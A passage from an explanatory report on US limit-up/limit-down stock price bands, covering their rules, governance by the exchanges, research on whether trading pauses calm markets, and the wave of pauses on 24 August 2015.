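LULD requires each venue to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures" reasonably designed to prevent trades outside the bands, rather than simply banning those trades. The single-price auctions that open, reopen and close a stock on its listing exchange are exempt, as are certain trades at prices unrelated to the current market.

Suppose a stock's band runs from $38 to $42. A venue's system must receive the band from the SIP and check each trade against it before executing. It must not let a big sell order push the price to $37, even if shares remain unsold. It also can't display offers below $38 or bids above $42, and it must stop matching orders when the listing exchange declares a pause. If a new band arrives a few milliseconds late and one trade goes through at $37.99, the venue hasn't necessarily broken the rule. It probably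 has broken the rule if it never tested its price check, or knew the check was failing and did nothing.

This standard makes sense when 17 exchanges and many private venues receive the same message at slightly different times, but it leaves much open to interpretation. In 2011 SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, asked whether the SEC should write the rule itself, because firms would need clear and consistent answers about which procedures were reasonable.

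The SEC supervises the exchanges and FINRA, which discipline their members. The exchanges must publish quarterly statistics and an annual review of LULD, and the SEC can demand a special report after a major market event. Market-wide halts are tested regularly. *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part* (Nikolova, 2018) describes the rule that made these tests compulsory for some NYSE members. Since 2022, members in a test have had to tell the NYSE if their systems can't process the halt messages. The exchanges must also analyze every real halt and report to the SEC within six months.

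Published fines for letting trades through the LULD price bands are hard to find, though penalties for careless orders are easier. FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA* describes one such penalty. In one incident, a client of the firm mistakenly entered a market order to sell 86,500 shares, and the price fell from $27.23 to $22.25 as the order filled. Because the case concerned erroneous orders, it is little evidence of how strictly anyone enforces LULD.

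Compliance is mostly automated, which may explain the lack of fines. A venue has little to gain from allowing a trade at a forbidden price, and the shared record of trades would make a pattern of violations easy to spot. Regulators may also deal with failures quietly. The options exchanges nullified about 5,000 options trades that were reported after the market-wide halts of March 2020 had begun, and Nasdaq reworked its systems to remove the delay.

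### Why the rivals went along

The exchanges proposed both the 2010 trial and LULD, but they had little choice. The SEC had asked for the trial, and Section 11A let the agency order joint action if they refused. By writing the rules themselves, the exchanges could at least choose the details.

The exchanges also had reasons to want a common rule. An exchange that slows or stops trading alone, as the NYSE did on 6 May, risks losing business to its competitors. If all exchanges stop for the same five minutes, none loses market share to a rival, and they lose only the trades that are never made later.

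Another crash could have hurt all the exchanges, and the SEC worried that more days like 6 May would undermine the integrity of the market. Most of the firms and associations that wrote to the SEC about LULD, including Vanguard and the trading firms GETCO and Knight, supported it or at least its aims.

It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, since the exchanges faced all of them at once. Legal compulsion was probably decisive in getting a rule that covered every exchange, because the advantages of stopping together had not been enough to make exchanges copy each other's halts before 2010, when they were free to do so. Once they were all bound, none had much reason to fight the rule.

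The rule also benefited primary listing exchanges, because only a stock's primary listing exchange may reopen it after a pause. Under the 2012 version, other exchanges had to wait up to ten minutes for it to do so. Since the changes that followed August 2015, they have had to wait until it holds a reopening auction. Peter Driscoll, an investment professional in Chicago, suggested letting exchanges compete for the right to reopen stocks, but the SEC kept the arrangement, noting that the 2010 trial had worked the same way.

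### Objections to exchanges governing themselves

Driscoll also objected that the exchanges had negotiated the plan under confidentiality agreements, a process he thought bypassed the public procedure federal agencies must normally follow when making rules. The SEC said in response to a similar objection that the exchanges' expertise made a joint plan as suitable as an SEC rule. The public could comment only on a finished proposal. On several disputed details, such as how long a limit state should last, the SEC accepted the exchanges' "considered collective judgment" and promised to revisit them during the pilot.

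Brokers and investors wanted a say in running the plan. The exchanges at first called even a non-voting advisory committee unnecessary, but agreed to create one before the SEC's decision. It includes representatives of brokers, private trading venues and investors, who may attend meetings and give their views before the operating committee decides. But the exchanges choose these advisers, can exclude them from confidential discussions, and don't have to follow their advice. The exchanges were still choosing advisers this way in August 2025, with applications going to the chair of the operating committee (LULD Plan, 2025).

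The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, asked the SEC in 2019 to put outsiders on the operating committee, arguing that this would make the committee better informed and less affected by conflicts of interest. SIFMA and IEX, an exchange with a vote, also signed the letter. The SEC made LULD permanent without changing the committee, saying the request was outside the scope of the amendment.

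The SEC itself has criticized the concentration of votes among a few exchange groups in the separate plans that govern shared market data. Exchanges have an obvious conflict of interest in those plans because they sell their own faster data in competition with the shared feed. The conflict is weaker for LULD, since no exchange can sell a way to avoid a pause. The critics' case is strongest on reopening auctions, because the listing exchanges vote on the rules that give them exclusive control of those auctions.

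Independent advice has had little effect so far. Two changes that another SEC advisory committee backed in 2016 did not take effect. The committee voted 15 to 1 to give stocks four minutes to leave a limit state instead of 15 seconds, and unanimously to raise the first market-wide threshold from 7% to 10%, according to The Trade's *SEC equity committee approves LULD and circuit breaker modifications*.

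## Limit-up/limit-down price bands for single stocks

The limit-up/limit-down procedure runs almost entirely without human decisions. One step is the limit state, in which a stock's price is stuck at the edge of its band. This state lasts 15 seconds, which the SEC's advisers wanted to lengthen. The procedure covers regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and a simpler version for overnight trading is due to start on 6 December 2026.

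### How the band follows the price

The SIP sets the band around a reference price, which is normally the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. Each trade counts equally, whether it is for 100 shares or 10,000. If the stock hasn't traded in the last five minutes, the previous reference price stays in effect.

The width of the band depends on the kind of stock and its price. The plan's rulebook, which the SEC published with proposed amendments in 2026, divides stocks into two tiers. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, along with exchange-traded products that trade more than $2 million a day on average. Tier 2 contains almost everything else, including all leveraged products, which aim to multiply the daily moves of an index. The band extends this far above and below the reference price:

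| Previous day's closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

For leveraged products, the SIP multiplies the percentage by the leverage. A fund that aims for three times an index's daily move and closed above $3 therefore has a band of 30% on either side. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less.

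The SIP recalculates the average continuously, but it changes the reference price only when the average is at least 1% away from it. Each reference price also stays in force for at least 30 seconds. For example, if a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $25.00 and a band from $23.75 to $26.25, the band does not change when the average falls 0.8% to $24.80. If the average falls 1.6% to $24.60, that becomes the new reference price once the old one has lasted 30 seconds, and the new band runs from $23.37 to $25.83.

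Because there is no five-minute average at the start of the day, the SIP normally uses the price from the listing exchange's opening auction as the first reference price and averages the trades from then on. If the exchange opens the stock without a trade, the SIP uses the previous day's closing price.

A wide band allows trades at bad prices, while a narrow one stops trading when a price has good reason to move. The exchanges originally also doubled the bands for the first 15 minutes of the day, because prices move most then. At 9:45 the bands suddenly narrowed around quotes that traders hadn't updated, and more than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes.

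In 2019 the SEC approved the exchanges' proposal to drop the wider morning bands. The exchanges' analysis of past data suggested that the number of stocks entering a limit state in those 15 minutes would rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day. They expected a smaller increase because they thought traders would learn to keep their quotes inside the narrower bands. The SEC accepted this argument but asked the exchanges to check later whether it had proved correct.

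### From the band to a pause and back

Suppose sellers push the best offer for the $25 stock down to $23.75, the bottom of its band. The stock enters a limit state, and the SIP flags the offers at $23.75 and stops moving the band. Buyers have 15 seconds to buy every share offered at that price. If they do, or if the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and the SIP immediately calculates a new band from the latest five-minute average. If even 100 shares are left after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must declare a trading pause.

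These 15 seconds help distinguish a price drop caused by a clumsy order from a real change in the stock's value. If somebody has sold too many shares at once, other traders will probably see $23.75 as a bargain and buy them. But if the company has just announced terrible results and nobody will pay more than $20, the offers at $23.75 will go unfilled until the pause begins.

A stock can also get stuck without entering a limit state. If the best bid is $23.50 and the best offer is $26.00, the bid is below the price band, so it can't execute, but no seller is offering shares at the bottom of the band. This is a straddle state under the LULD rules. The listing exchange can choose to declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. Each listing exchange writes its own policy for this decision, which is one of the few in the procedure that depend on judgment.

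During a pause, orders collect as they do in a market-wide halt. After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to hold a reopening auction. It sets a range of acceptable prices, and if the orders would match outside that range, it extends the auction and widens the range. Trading resumes everywhere once the exchange reports an auction price. That price becomes the new reference price, so if it is $20.40, the band runs from $19.38 to $21.42.

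If the listing exchange's systems fail, other venues may resume trading without an auction, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The SIP then uses the edge of the band where the stock got stuck as the reference price and triples the width of the band for 30 seconds, which gives buyers and sellers more room to find a price. The $25 stock would restart with a band from $20.19 to $27.31. If a pause runs into the last ten minutes of the day, the listing exchange skips the reopening and goes straight to its closing auction.

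### A speed limit on prices

LULD limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far it can fall in a day, because the band follows the price. The rulebook does not specify a maximum speed, but simple arithmetic gives an approximate one.

If trades come at even intervals and the price has been falling steadily for at least five minutes, the average price over those five minutes is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago. So a stock falling by *r* percent a minute trades about 2.5 × *r* percent below its average. If a 5% band followed the average perfectly, the stock would reach the bottom of the band when 2.5 × *r* = 5, or when it was falling by 2% a minute.

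The real band lags because the SIP updates the reference price only after the average has moved by 1%. Just before an update, the reference price is about 1% above the average, so the stock reaches the band when 2.5 × *r* + 1 = 5, which gives *r* = 1.6% a minute. A large stock can therefore fall steadily at up to roughly 1.6% to 2% a minute without reaching the band, depending on how closely the band follows the average.

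A slower fall can continue all day without a pause. If a stock falls 1% a minute, its price stays within about 3.5% of the reference price. At that speed, a $25 stock would fall to about $18.50 in half an hour without touching its band. With a 10% band, which covers most Tier 2 stocks above $3, a stock can fall roughly twice as fast without triggering a pause.

Procter & Gamble's fall on 6 May 2010 averaged roughly 10% a minute, and a 5% band would easily have stopped it. The E-mini's steepest fall that day averaged a little over 1% a minute, and stocks falling at that pace would probably have stayed inside their bands. LULD therefore limits falls in stocks that drop much faster than the market did that day, while the market-wide circuit breaker covers slower falls in the whole market.

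The 2010 trial paused a stock after a 10% move within five minutes, which for a steady fall is also 2% a minute, so LULD is hardly stricter on a large stock that falls steadily. The two differ mainly in sudden falls, where LULD's band blocks the bad trades instead of pausing the stock after they happen.

Trading is rarely so even. In a panic, trades usually come faster as the price drops, so the newest and lowest prices make up more of the average. The band then follows the price down more closely and lets it fall faster than 2% a minute. This is a weakness of averaging by trade instead of by minute, because it allows faster falls when selling is most frantic.

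### Who gets paused

The committee of exchanges that runs LULD publishes counts of these events. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these totals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29.2% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22.5% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +17.7% |

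About eight in nine limit states ended without a pause. According to the SEC, both the exchanges and SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found that over 90% ended in less than five seconds. Usually, buyers take the offers or sellers cancel them almost at once, before a person watching the screen could react.

The median day in 2025 had 37 pauses. They were most frequent just after the open, with 17% of the year's pauses falling in the first 15 minutes, which make up less than 4% of the trading day. Straddle states are also concentrated just after the open. The LULD Operating Committee considers them much less important than pauses because they usually mean only that quotes are far apart, which is common early in the morning.

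Small companies accounted for most of the pauses. About 65% were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which made up 41% of securities. The roughly 270 stocks below 75 cents together averaged about seven pauses a day, so each was nearly four times as likely to pause as a Tier 2 share at $3 or more. The thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 together averaged less than one pause every two days, even though the collapse of two large companies' share prices, Accenture's and Procter & Gamble's, helped bring the rule about.

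It isn't clear why pauses increased in 2025. The committee's measure of quote volatility rose by 17% to 22% in every other group but fell by 1% in Tier 2 company shares. Yet midday pauses in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more rose by about 30%.

The committee concluded that the bands needed no recalibration. Its counts give that conclusion little support, because they show how often trading stopped but not what prices did afterwards. The counts alone can't show whether 10,000 pauses in a year prevented bad trades or needlessly interrupted normal trading.

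### False alarms from a bad reference price

Many early pauses were unnecessary. When a thinly traded stock opened without a trade, the SIP originally used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer as the first reference price. Suppose a fund was worth $40, but the only quotes at 9:30 were a bid at $30 and an offer at $80. The midpoint was $55, so even with the band doubled to 20%, the lowest price allowed was $44. Nobody could sell the fund for its $40 value, so it was likely to pause even though that value had not changed.

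In 2016 the exchanges began using the previous day's closing price as the reference price for these stocks. In a study for the SEC, *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that the frequency of trading pauses fell by more than 75%. The study simply compared the periods before and after the change, so calmer markets could explain some of the drop. But the drop was largest in Tier 2 stocks and in the first half hour of trading, where one would expect bad opening prices to cause the most pauses. This pattern and the size of the drop are convincing evidence that the old reference price had caused most of the pauses.

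### Do pauses calm a stock?

Pauses triggered by genuine alarms are harder to judge. Prices might have settled down without them, as they might have without CME's five-second pause in 2010, so comparing the minutes before and after a pause will usually make it look effective.

Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues made this comparison in *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020) for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. They found 8,896 halts in individual stocks and funds on 20 trading venues between April and December 2016. They removed halts that came close to another halt or to the start or end of the day, and those with too little data, which left 4,250.

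In the ten minutes after a halt, volatility was on average 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a percent) lower than in the ten minutes before. The gap between the best bid and the best offer was 0.79 basis points wider, an extra fifth of a cent on a €25 share. In the first two minutes, the gap was 3.44 basis points wider and volatility showed no clear change. Traders seem to have been cautious at first and then settled down, but the effects of a typical halt were small.

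The results for 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, were much more dramatic. Guillaumie and colleagues counted 1,250 halts that day, more than half of them in clusters. After a cluster of halts, volatility was 24 basis points lower than before it, and the gap between bids and offers was 60 basis points narrower. But markets had just absorbed an enormous surprise and would probably have calmed down over the following minutes even without the halts. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no comparison group for volatility. Stocks that had almost reached their trigger could have served as one, but only about half the venues disclosed their triggers.

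They did have a comparison for a different question, whether the auction after a halt helps find the right price. They took the part of each price change that the trend before the halt did not predict, and measured how much of it already appeared in the auction price. For large stocks, the share was about 30%, compared with 12% in ordinary midday auctions. Midday auctions interrupt calm trading, so they aren't an ideal benchmark, but the result suggests that auctions after halts help find the right price and don't just delay the next trade.

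#### Nasdaq and Tokyo

Hautsch and Horvath made a better comparison for US pauses in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (2017). They compared 1,513 Nasdaq pauses between June 2010 and June 2014, 400 under the 2010 trial and 1,113 under LULD, with sharp price moves in the same stocks from before the trial, when no pause was possible. If volatility fell by less after the pauses than after the earlier moves, that would be evidence against pausing.

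During a pause, many traders placed orders against the direction of the price move, and the prices implied by the waiting orders quickly settled near the level at which the stock later traded. Buyers also began stepping in before the pause, apparently because they knew a pause would protect them if the price kept falling. This is close to what Greenwald and Stein had hoped for. Since most of the adjustment came early in the pause, Hautsch and Horvath thought that having a pause mattered more than its length.

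But volatility and trading volume were higher than in the comparison cases, both before the pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards. Bid-ask spreads were also wider. The rise before the pause fits the magnet effect. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) concluded that pauses cause extra volatility rather than calming markets.

The comparison calls for caution because it is between different years, and trading changed between them. Hautsch and Horvath showed that volatility and liquidity were similar in the two periods, but they could not rule out every other difference. Their data also end two years before the exchanges fixed the opening reference price. If some of the LULD pauses in the sample were false alarms, the disruption they caused is weak evidence about pauses that follow a real collapse.

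Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They made use of Tokyo's practice of setting triggers in yen instead of percentages. For example, a ¥30 trigger pauses a ¥1,000 stock after a 3% move and a ¥1,400 stock after a move of about 2.1%. If a shock moves both by 2.5%, only the second pauses, for a reason that has little to do with how bad the news is. Researchers can then compare the two without needing data from a period when the rule didn't exist.

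Kasahara and Yamada studied the 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to March 2021 and found that pauses reduced volatility, narrowed the gap between bids and offers, and helped prices adjust. Most of the pauses came at the morning open, where they affected almost 9% of stock-days. On 13 March 2020, for example, Toyota would have opened at ¥5,850 at 9:00, but a pause delayed the open until 9:09, and new buy orders raised the opening price to ¥5,926.

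This design gives better evidence of what pauses cause, provided that a stock's distance from its trigger affects later trading only by making a pause more likely. Share prices could affect trading in other ways, for example because the smallest permitted price step is a larger percentage of a low-priced share. The Tokyo pause also differs considerably from the American one. It can end as soon as enough orders arrive on the other side, and half of the pauses at the open last three minutes or less. Results for large Japanese companies at the 9 a.m. open might not hold for small American companies later in the day.

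The two studies also make different comparisons, so both could be right. Hautsch and Horvath compare a market with a pause rule to one without, so their result includes the effect of any rush to trade before a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compare stocks that pause with stocks that don't, in a market where everyone knows the rule. A rule could make traders more nervous as a price approaches the trigger, even if each pause then calms trading in the paused stock.

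The pauses in Tokyo helped least in very volatile stocks that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling. This is a serious limitation because regulators most want a pause to work in those conditions.

#### Evidence from the staged rollout

The 2010 trial offers another test because it covered the largest companies first and smaller ones months later. Brogaard and Roshak compared stocks that had a breaker with stocks that did not yet have one. According to Guillaumie and colleagues' summary of the study, extreme price moves became rarer and less severe under the breaker, and there was no sign of a magnet effect. Well-informed traders apparently held back as a price neared its trigger to avoid being trapped by a pause. Hautsch and Horvath report that the study also found that prices reacted too little to news.

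This is probably the most relevant evidence on whether a breaker prevents crashes in individual stocks, since it accounts for the extreme moves that didn't happen as well as those that did. But the covered stocks were larger than the uncovered ones and may have been recovering from 2010 at a different pace. The evidence also concerns the old breaker rather than the price bands.

Pauses may affect other stocks too. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, another study of the 2010 trial, found surges in volume, volatility and the gap between bids and offers around the price moves that triggered pauses, as well as spillovers to stocks that kept trading. It suggests that arbitrageurs who trade related stocks together transmit these effects. Brugler and Linton compared halts with near misses on the London Stock Exchange and concluded that halts helped stop trouble from spreading, although trading in the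 halted stock itself got worse after a price fall. These findings are hard to reconcile, and the effect on other stocks remains unresolved.

The evidence that pauses help traders find a price is fairly strong, with support from studies from Nasdaq, Tokyo and the EU. The evidence that pauses reduce volatility is much weaker. The case for price bands depends less on either claim, because a band that blocks a sale at one cent protects the seller even if the pause that follows does not calm trading.

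#### When rivals are free to keep trading

European exchanges set their own halts, and a stock halted on its main exchange may continue to trade on others. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading on the other exchanges fell drastically during these halts, as investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price. They call this effect a "hidden" circuit breaker.

If investors mostly wait anyway, a rule that stops trading on every exchange takes little business away from rival exchanges, which may be one more reason why US exchanges have not fought LULD. But investors' own caution is a poor substitute for a pause on every exchange, because trading is dangerous when most others are waiting, as sellers on nearly empty exchanges found on 6 May 2010.

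### When the machinery fails

Because exchanges share the LULD rule, a failure at one can disrupt trading on the others. On 24 January 2023, the NYSE failed to hold opening auctions in more than 250 of its stocks, including some of America's largest companies. The exchange blamed a manual error involving its disaster-recovery system. An opening auction normally combines everyone's orders to set a single price, which LULD uses as its first reference price. Trading began without that price in the affected stocks. Prices swung wildly, dozens of stocks paused, and the NYSE later cancelled thousands of trades.

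On 3 June 2024, the SIP that serves NYSE-listed stocks published faulty price bands, which set off pauses in about 40 stocks. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had been trading above $600,000, appeared to have dropped to $185.10. The NYSE cancelled the erroneous trades. The SIP's operator said a new software release might have caused the problem, and it went back to the earlier version.

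Under LULD, every venue uses the price bands sent by the SIP, so one wrong message can halt trading in a stock everywhere for no good reason or fail to block an absurd price. The rules let a venue calculate its own bands if the SIP hasn't sent any yet, but they provide no fallback for bands that arrive on time but are wrong. Letting each venue overrule the SIP would guard against these errors, but it would also bring back the problem of May 2010, when each exchange decided for itself whether to stop trading.

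## 24 August 2015: 1,278 pauses in one day

The first sharp market-wide fall under LULD came on Monday 24 August 2015, just over two years after the system began. Exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times that day, compared with about 39 times on a typical day. Most of the pauses came in the first hour of trading and affected exchange-traded products (ETPs), many of which paused again within minutes of reopening.

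### The first fifteen minutes

Shares in Shanghai had fallen 8.5% overnight. SEC staff described what followed in New York in *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note published that December. By 9:25 a.m. the E-mini had fallen 5%, its limit before the stock market opened, and it stopped trading until 9:30. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

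Of the 41 largest companies, 21 (51%) fell at least 10% at some point that day, compared with 30% of the other 4,000 or so.

Much of the selling came from market orders. In the first half hour, they accounted for 6.5 times as many shares on the NYSE as in the same period in July, and 7.7 times as many in ETPs on NYSE Arca, where most ETPs are listed, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE by Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016). Many of these orders had probably started as investors' stop orders. SEC staff found that bids and offers close to the current price had shrunk by more than 70% in the largest companies and more than 90% in ETPs.

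Many NYSE stocks opened late that morning. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca open all their stocks electronically at 9:30. On the NYSE, a market maker assigned to each stock can delay the opening when buyers and sellers are far apart. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, and by 9:45 it had opened 86%. The unopened stocks could trade on other exchanges, but traders had no opening auction price to go by.

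Two NYSE rules made it harder to guess where these stocks would open. Under Rule 48, which the exchange used that morning, market makers did not have to publish the likely range of opening prices. At 9:35, the NYSE also stopped publishing the imbalance between buy and sell orders, even for stocks that had not opened.

Late openings were a problem for firms that make markets in funds, which rely on the prices of the funds' holdings, but they can't be the whole explanation. QQQ holds only Nasdaq-listed stocks, all of which opened at 9:30, and it still traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. Funds that hold foreign shares also trade every day while the foreign markets are closed. The NYSE had an obvious interest in playing down its late openings, but QQQ is good evidence that they weren't the only cause.

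Market makers gave Wilson and colleagues other reasons for holding back. Some had reached their own risk limits, and some of their programs had probably shut down because they wrongly classified the extreme prices as faulty data. Others worried that a market-wide halt would leave them unable to sell what they had just bought.

### Where the pauses fell

The SEC staff note reported 1,058 pauses in 327 ETPs and 220 pauses in other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80% of ETPs did not pause, and the pauses were concentrated in a small group of funds that paused repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues found that 79 securities listed on NYSE Arca paused at least five times each, totaling 552 pauses.

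In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) sorted 926 ETFs into quarters by various measures to find what the paused funds had in common. Funds in the quarter that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the quarter that moved with it least. Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest, and funds whose order books had thinned most were five times as likely as those whose books had thinned least. Fund size made no consistent difference.

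This fits the simple explanation that investors rushed to get out of US shares and sold whatever funds gave them that exposure. Gerig and Murphy also showed that four of their measures could perfectly separate 20 similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but they fitted the model to the same 20 funds after the event, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

Large stocks, by contrast, could fall a long way without pausing. Six of the 41 largest fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, but only one of them paused. LULD measured the fall from the opening price, not from Friday's close, and until 9:45 the bands were twice their normal width. A large stock that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $90 could fall to $81 before it reached the bottom of its band.

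### Two funds with the same shares

The funds SPY and IVV both hold the S&P 500 companies. Trading in IVV paused twice that morning, while trading in SPY did not pause. SPY's lowest price corresponded to an S&P 500 level of 1,829 and IVV's to 1,480, according to *Market Structure Risks Revealed in August 2015*, a comment letter to an SEC advisory committee. Someone who sold IVV at its low got about 19% less for the same underlying shares than someone who sold SPY at its low.

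The consulting firm Cornerstone Research studied these funds in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Between IVV's two pauses, the gap between its best bid and best offer widened to more than 250 times its normal size, while the E-mini's was only about 50% wider than usual. SPY and a similar Vanguard fund stayed fairly close to the futures price throughout.

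So traders had a good idea of what the 500 companies were worth while IVV was trading far too low. A firm could in principle have made a large profit by buying IVV and selling SPY. Too few firms were willing or able to do so, which suggests that missing information was not the main problem for IVV.

Trading in other funds was paused for much longer that morning. According to the comment letter, SPLV, a fund of 100 S&P 500 stocks chosen for their low volatility, paused 11 times. Each pause lasts at least five minutes, so investors could not trade it for at least 55 minutes of the day.

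### How one pause led to the next

The rules in force that morning made it easier for a fund's price to fall than to recover. The band for a large fund narrowed from 10% to 5% at 9:45. NYSE Arca also limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction. For funds above $50, the limit was 1%.

Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share throughout the morning, but a wave of market orders hits it just after the open. These prices are invented, but they follow the rules of the time:

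| Time | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The fund opens at its fair value | $95.00 |
| 9:34 | Sellers push it to the bottom of its 10% band, and it pauses | $85.50 |
| 9:39 | It reopens 1% lower, the most the auction allows, with many sell orders unfilled | $84.65 |
| 9:40 | Those orders push it to the bottom of the new band, and it pauses again | $76.19 |
| 9:45 | It reopens 1% lower, and the band narrows to 5% | $75.43 |
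| 9:45 | Buyers push it to the top of the band, and it pauses | $79.20 |
| 9:50 | It reopens at $79.99, reaches the top of the band and pauses | $83.99 |
| 9:55 | It reopens at $84.83, reaches the top of the band and pauses | $89.07 |
| 10:01 | It reopens at $89.96, reaches the top of the band and pauses | $94.46 |
| 10:06 | It reopens at its fair value | $95.00 |

Trading in the fund pauses twice as its price falls and four times as it rises. For the last 21 minutes, buyers are willing to pay the fair price, but the rules do not allow trades at that price.

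The actual pauses followed the same pattern. According to Wilson and colleagues, more than 60% of the day's pauses came when a price was rising, and 88% of those came after the bands narrowed at 9:45. Fifty securities paused at 9:45 itself. A market maker told the NYSE that, because the bands were wider at the open, prices took the "elevator down" then and the "stairs up" afterwards.

Auctions that reopened trading at prices where buy and sell orders didn't balance were a large part of the problem. At 9:39 in the example, orders might balance at $80, but the auction can't go below $84.65. It fills as many orders as it can at that price, and the unfilled sell orders start the next fall. The SEC staff note also found that Arca's narrow limits slowed the rebound and may have caused further pauses, as Financial Advisor reported.

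Unlike the fund in the example, many thinly traded funds started with a bad reference price, because the SIP was still using the midpoint of their opening quotes. Such a fund could pause while moving toward its true value, reopen too close to the wrong price because of the auction limits, and pause again. Wilson and colleagues thought that bad reference prices had caused many of the early pauses.

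Trading sometimes restarted without price bands. When a listing exchange announced a reopening price, the other exchanges could start trading before the SIP sent the new bands. The delay was typically only a few milliseconds, but in that time an order waiting on another exchange could execute far from the auction price, and the stock could then pause again immediately. Wilson and colleagues counted 4,059 trades outside the bands in 453 securities.

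Pauses also spread from one security to another, because they interfered with hedging. A market maker that buys a fund for $90 when its holdings are worth $93 can normally lock in the difference by borrowing shares of those holdings and selling them, which is called selling short. That doesn't work if many of the holdings are paused or haven't started trading. An SEC rule also made short selling harder that morning. After a stock has fallen 10%, the rule allows most short sales only at a price above the best bid, and it took effect in more than 2,000 securities.

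A market maker that can't hedge might bid $80 for the fund instead of $90. The next market orders then push the price down to $80, and trading in the fund pauses. The pause traps any firm that has bought this fund and sold a similar one short. If the similar fund starts to recover, the firm loses money on the short position and can't sell the paused fund to make up the loss. After a few experiences like that, the firm will probably bid less for other funds too.

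### Why the whole market did not stop

A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have triggered the market-wide circuit breaker. SPY fell 7.8%, and the value of its holdings, based on the latest trades on any exchange, fell 8%. But the official index fell only 5.2%, so the breaker did not trip.

The difference came mainly from the unopened stocks. The index provider generally used the last price from each stock's primary listing exchange. If an NYSE stock had not opened there, the index used Friday's closing price, even if the stock was trading much lower elsewhere. For example, if stocks making up 40% of the index have not opened and the other 60% are down 8%, the official index shows a fall of only 4.8%. The index stayed well above the prices of SPY and the E-mini until about 9:42, by which time the worst of the fall was over.

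The exchanges followed the rule, but the rule relied on an outdated number. It was least reliable when order imbalances kept many stocks from opening, which is also when a halt is most likely to help.

Stopping the market might not have been better, though. A halt at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50 and interrupted the recovery in SPY, which was above its opening price by 9:40. But a halt might have helped investors in the funds that kept pausing, because those funds and their holdings could have resumed trading at about the same time.

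BlackRock argued in a paper, quoted at length in the comment letter, that a market-wide halt should take effect when normal market mechanisms have stopped working, as it thought they had that morning. The NYSE suggested studying an extra trigger based on the number of paused securities. The comment letter objected that halting thousands of stocks mostly to deal with problems in ETFs would be drastic. This objection seems fair for a trigger that counts ETFs, but weaker for one that counts only paused S&P 500 companies, an option the NYSE also raised.

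### Did the pauses protect investors?

Almost everyone who commented agreed that the price bands had prevented some very bad trades. The disagreement was about what happened after trading stopped.

The Investment Company Institute thought the pauses had worked, but that the reopenings had not worked because each exchange had its own auction rules. BlackRock was more critical and thought the nearly 1,300 pauses showed a limitation of LULD when the whole market is falling. Both had an interest in blaming the trading rules rather than the design of ETFs.

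Reginald Browne, a senior managing director in ETF trading, surveyed asset managers and trading firms and sent the results to the SEC in October 2015. His respondents thought LULD had prevented many erroneous trades but had also slowed the recovery, and that the five-minute pauses had been too short for prices to settle. Browne wanted wider bands on volatile days and pauses that lasted until the exchange had filled the order that caused them.

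The comment letter took the opposite view from BlackRock and argued for slowing trading instead of stopping it. According to Markets Media, an SEC advisory subcommittee also proposed an alternative to the existing pauses, which would let a stock trade at its limit price for two minutes, as futures do, before order matching stopped. The subcommittee's chair, Eric Noll of the broker Convergex, said too few traders took part in reopening auctions.

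The best evidence that the price bands offered protection is the drop in cancelled trades. Exchanges cancelled about 20 trades on 24 August 2015, compared with 20,761 on 6 May 2010. The ban on stub quotes contributed to the drop, and the two days differed in other ways, but a drop this large is hard to explain without the price bands.

The bands did not stop investors from selling at terrible prices. According to the comment letter, one fund of medium-sized companies, MDYV, traded as much as 47% away from its index. Less traded funds had 20% bands before 9:45, so three falls of that size in a row could cut a price almost in half. The two pauses on the way down would have done little to help an investor whose stop order sold at the bottom.

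The evidence can't settle whether the pauses made the falls worse, because there are no similar funds that kept trading to compare. The funds that paused most also had the widest gaps between bids and offers, but the bad trading conditions may have caused the pauses. IVV, for example, must already have been falling sharply to trigger its first pause. Moise and Flaherty found in earlier LULD data that prices tended to return to their previous band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses followed a brief shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a real change in value.

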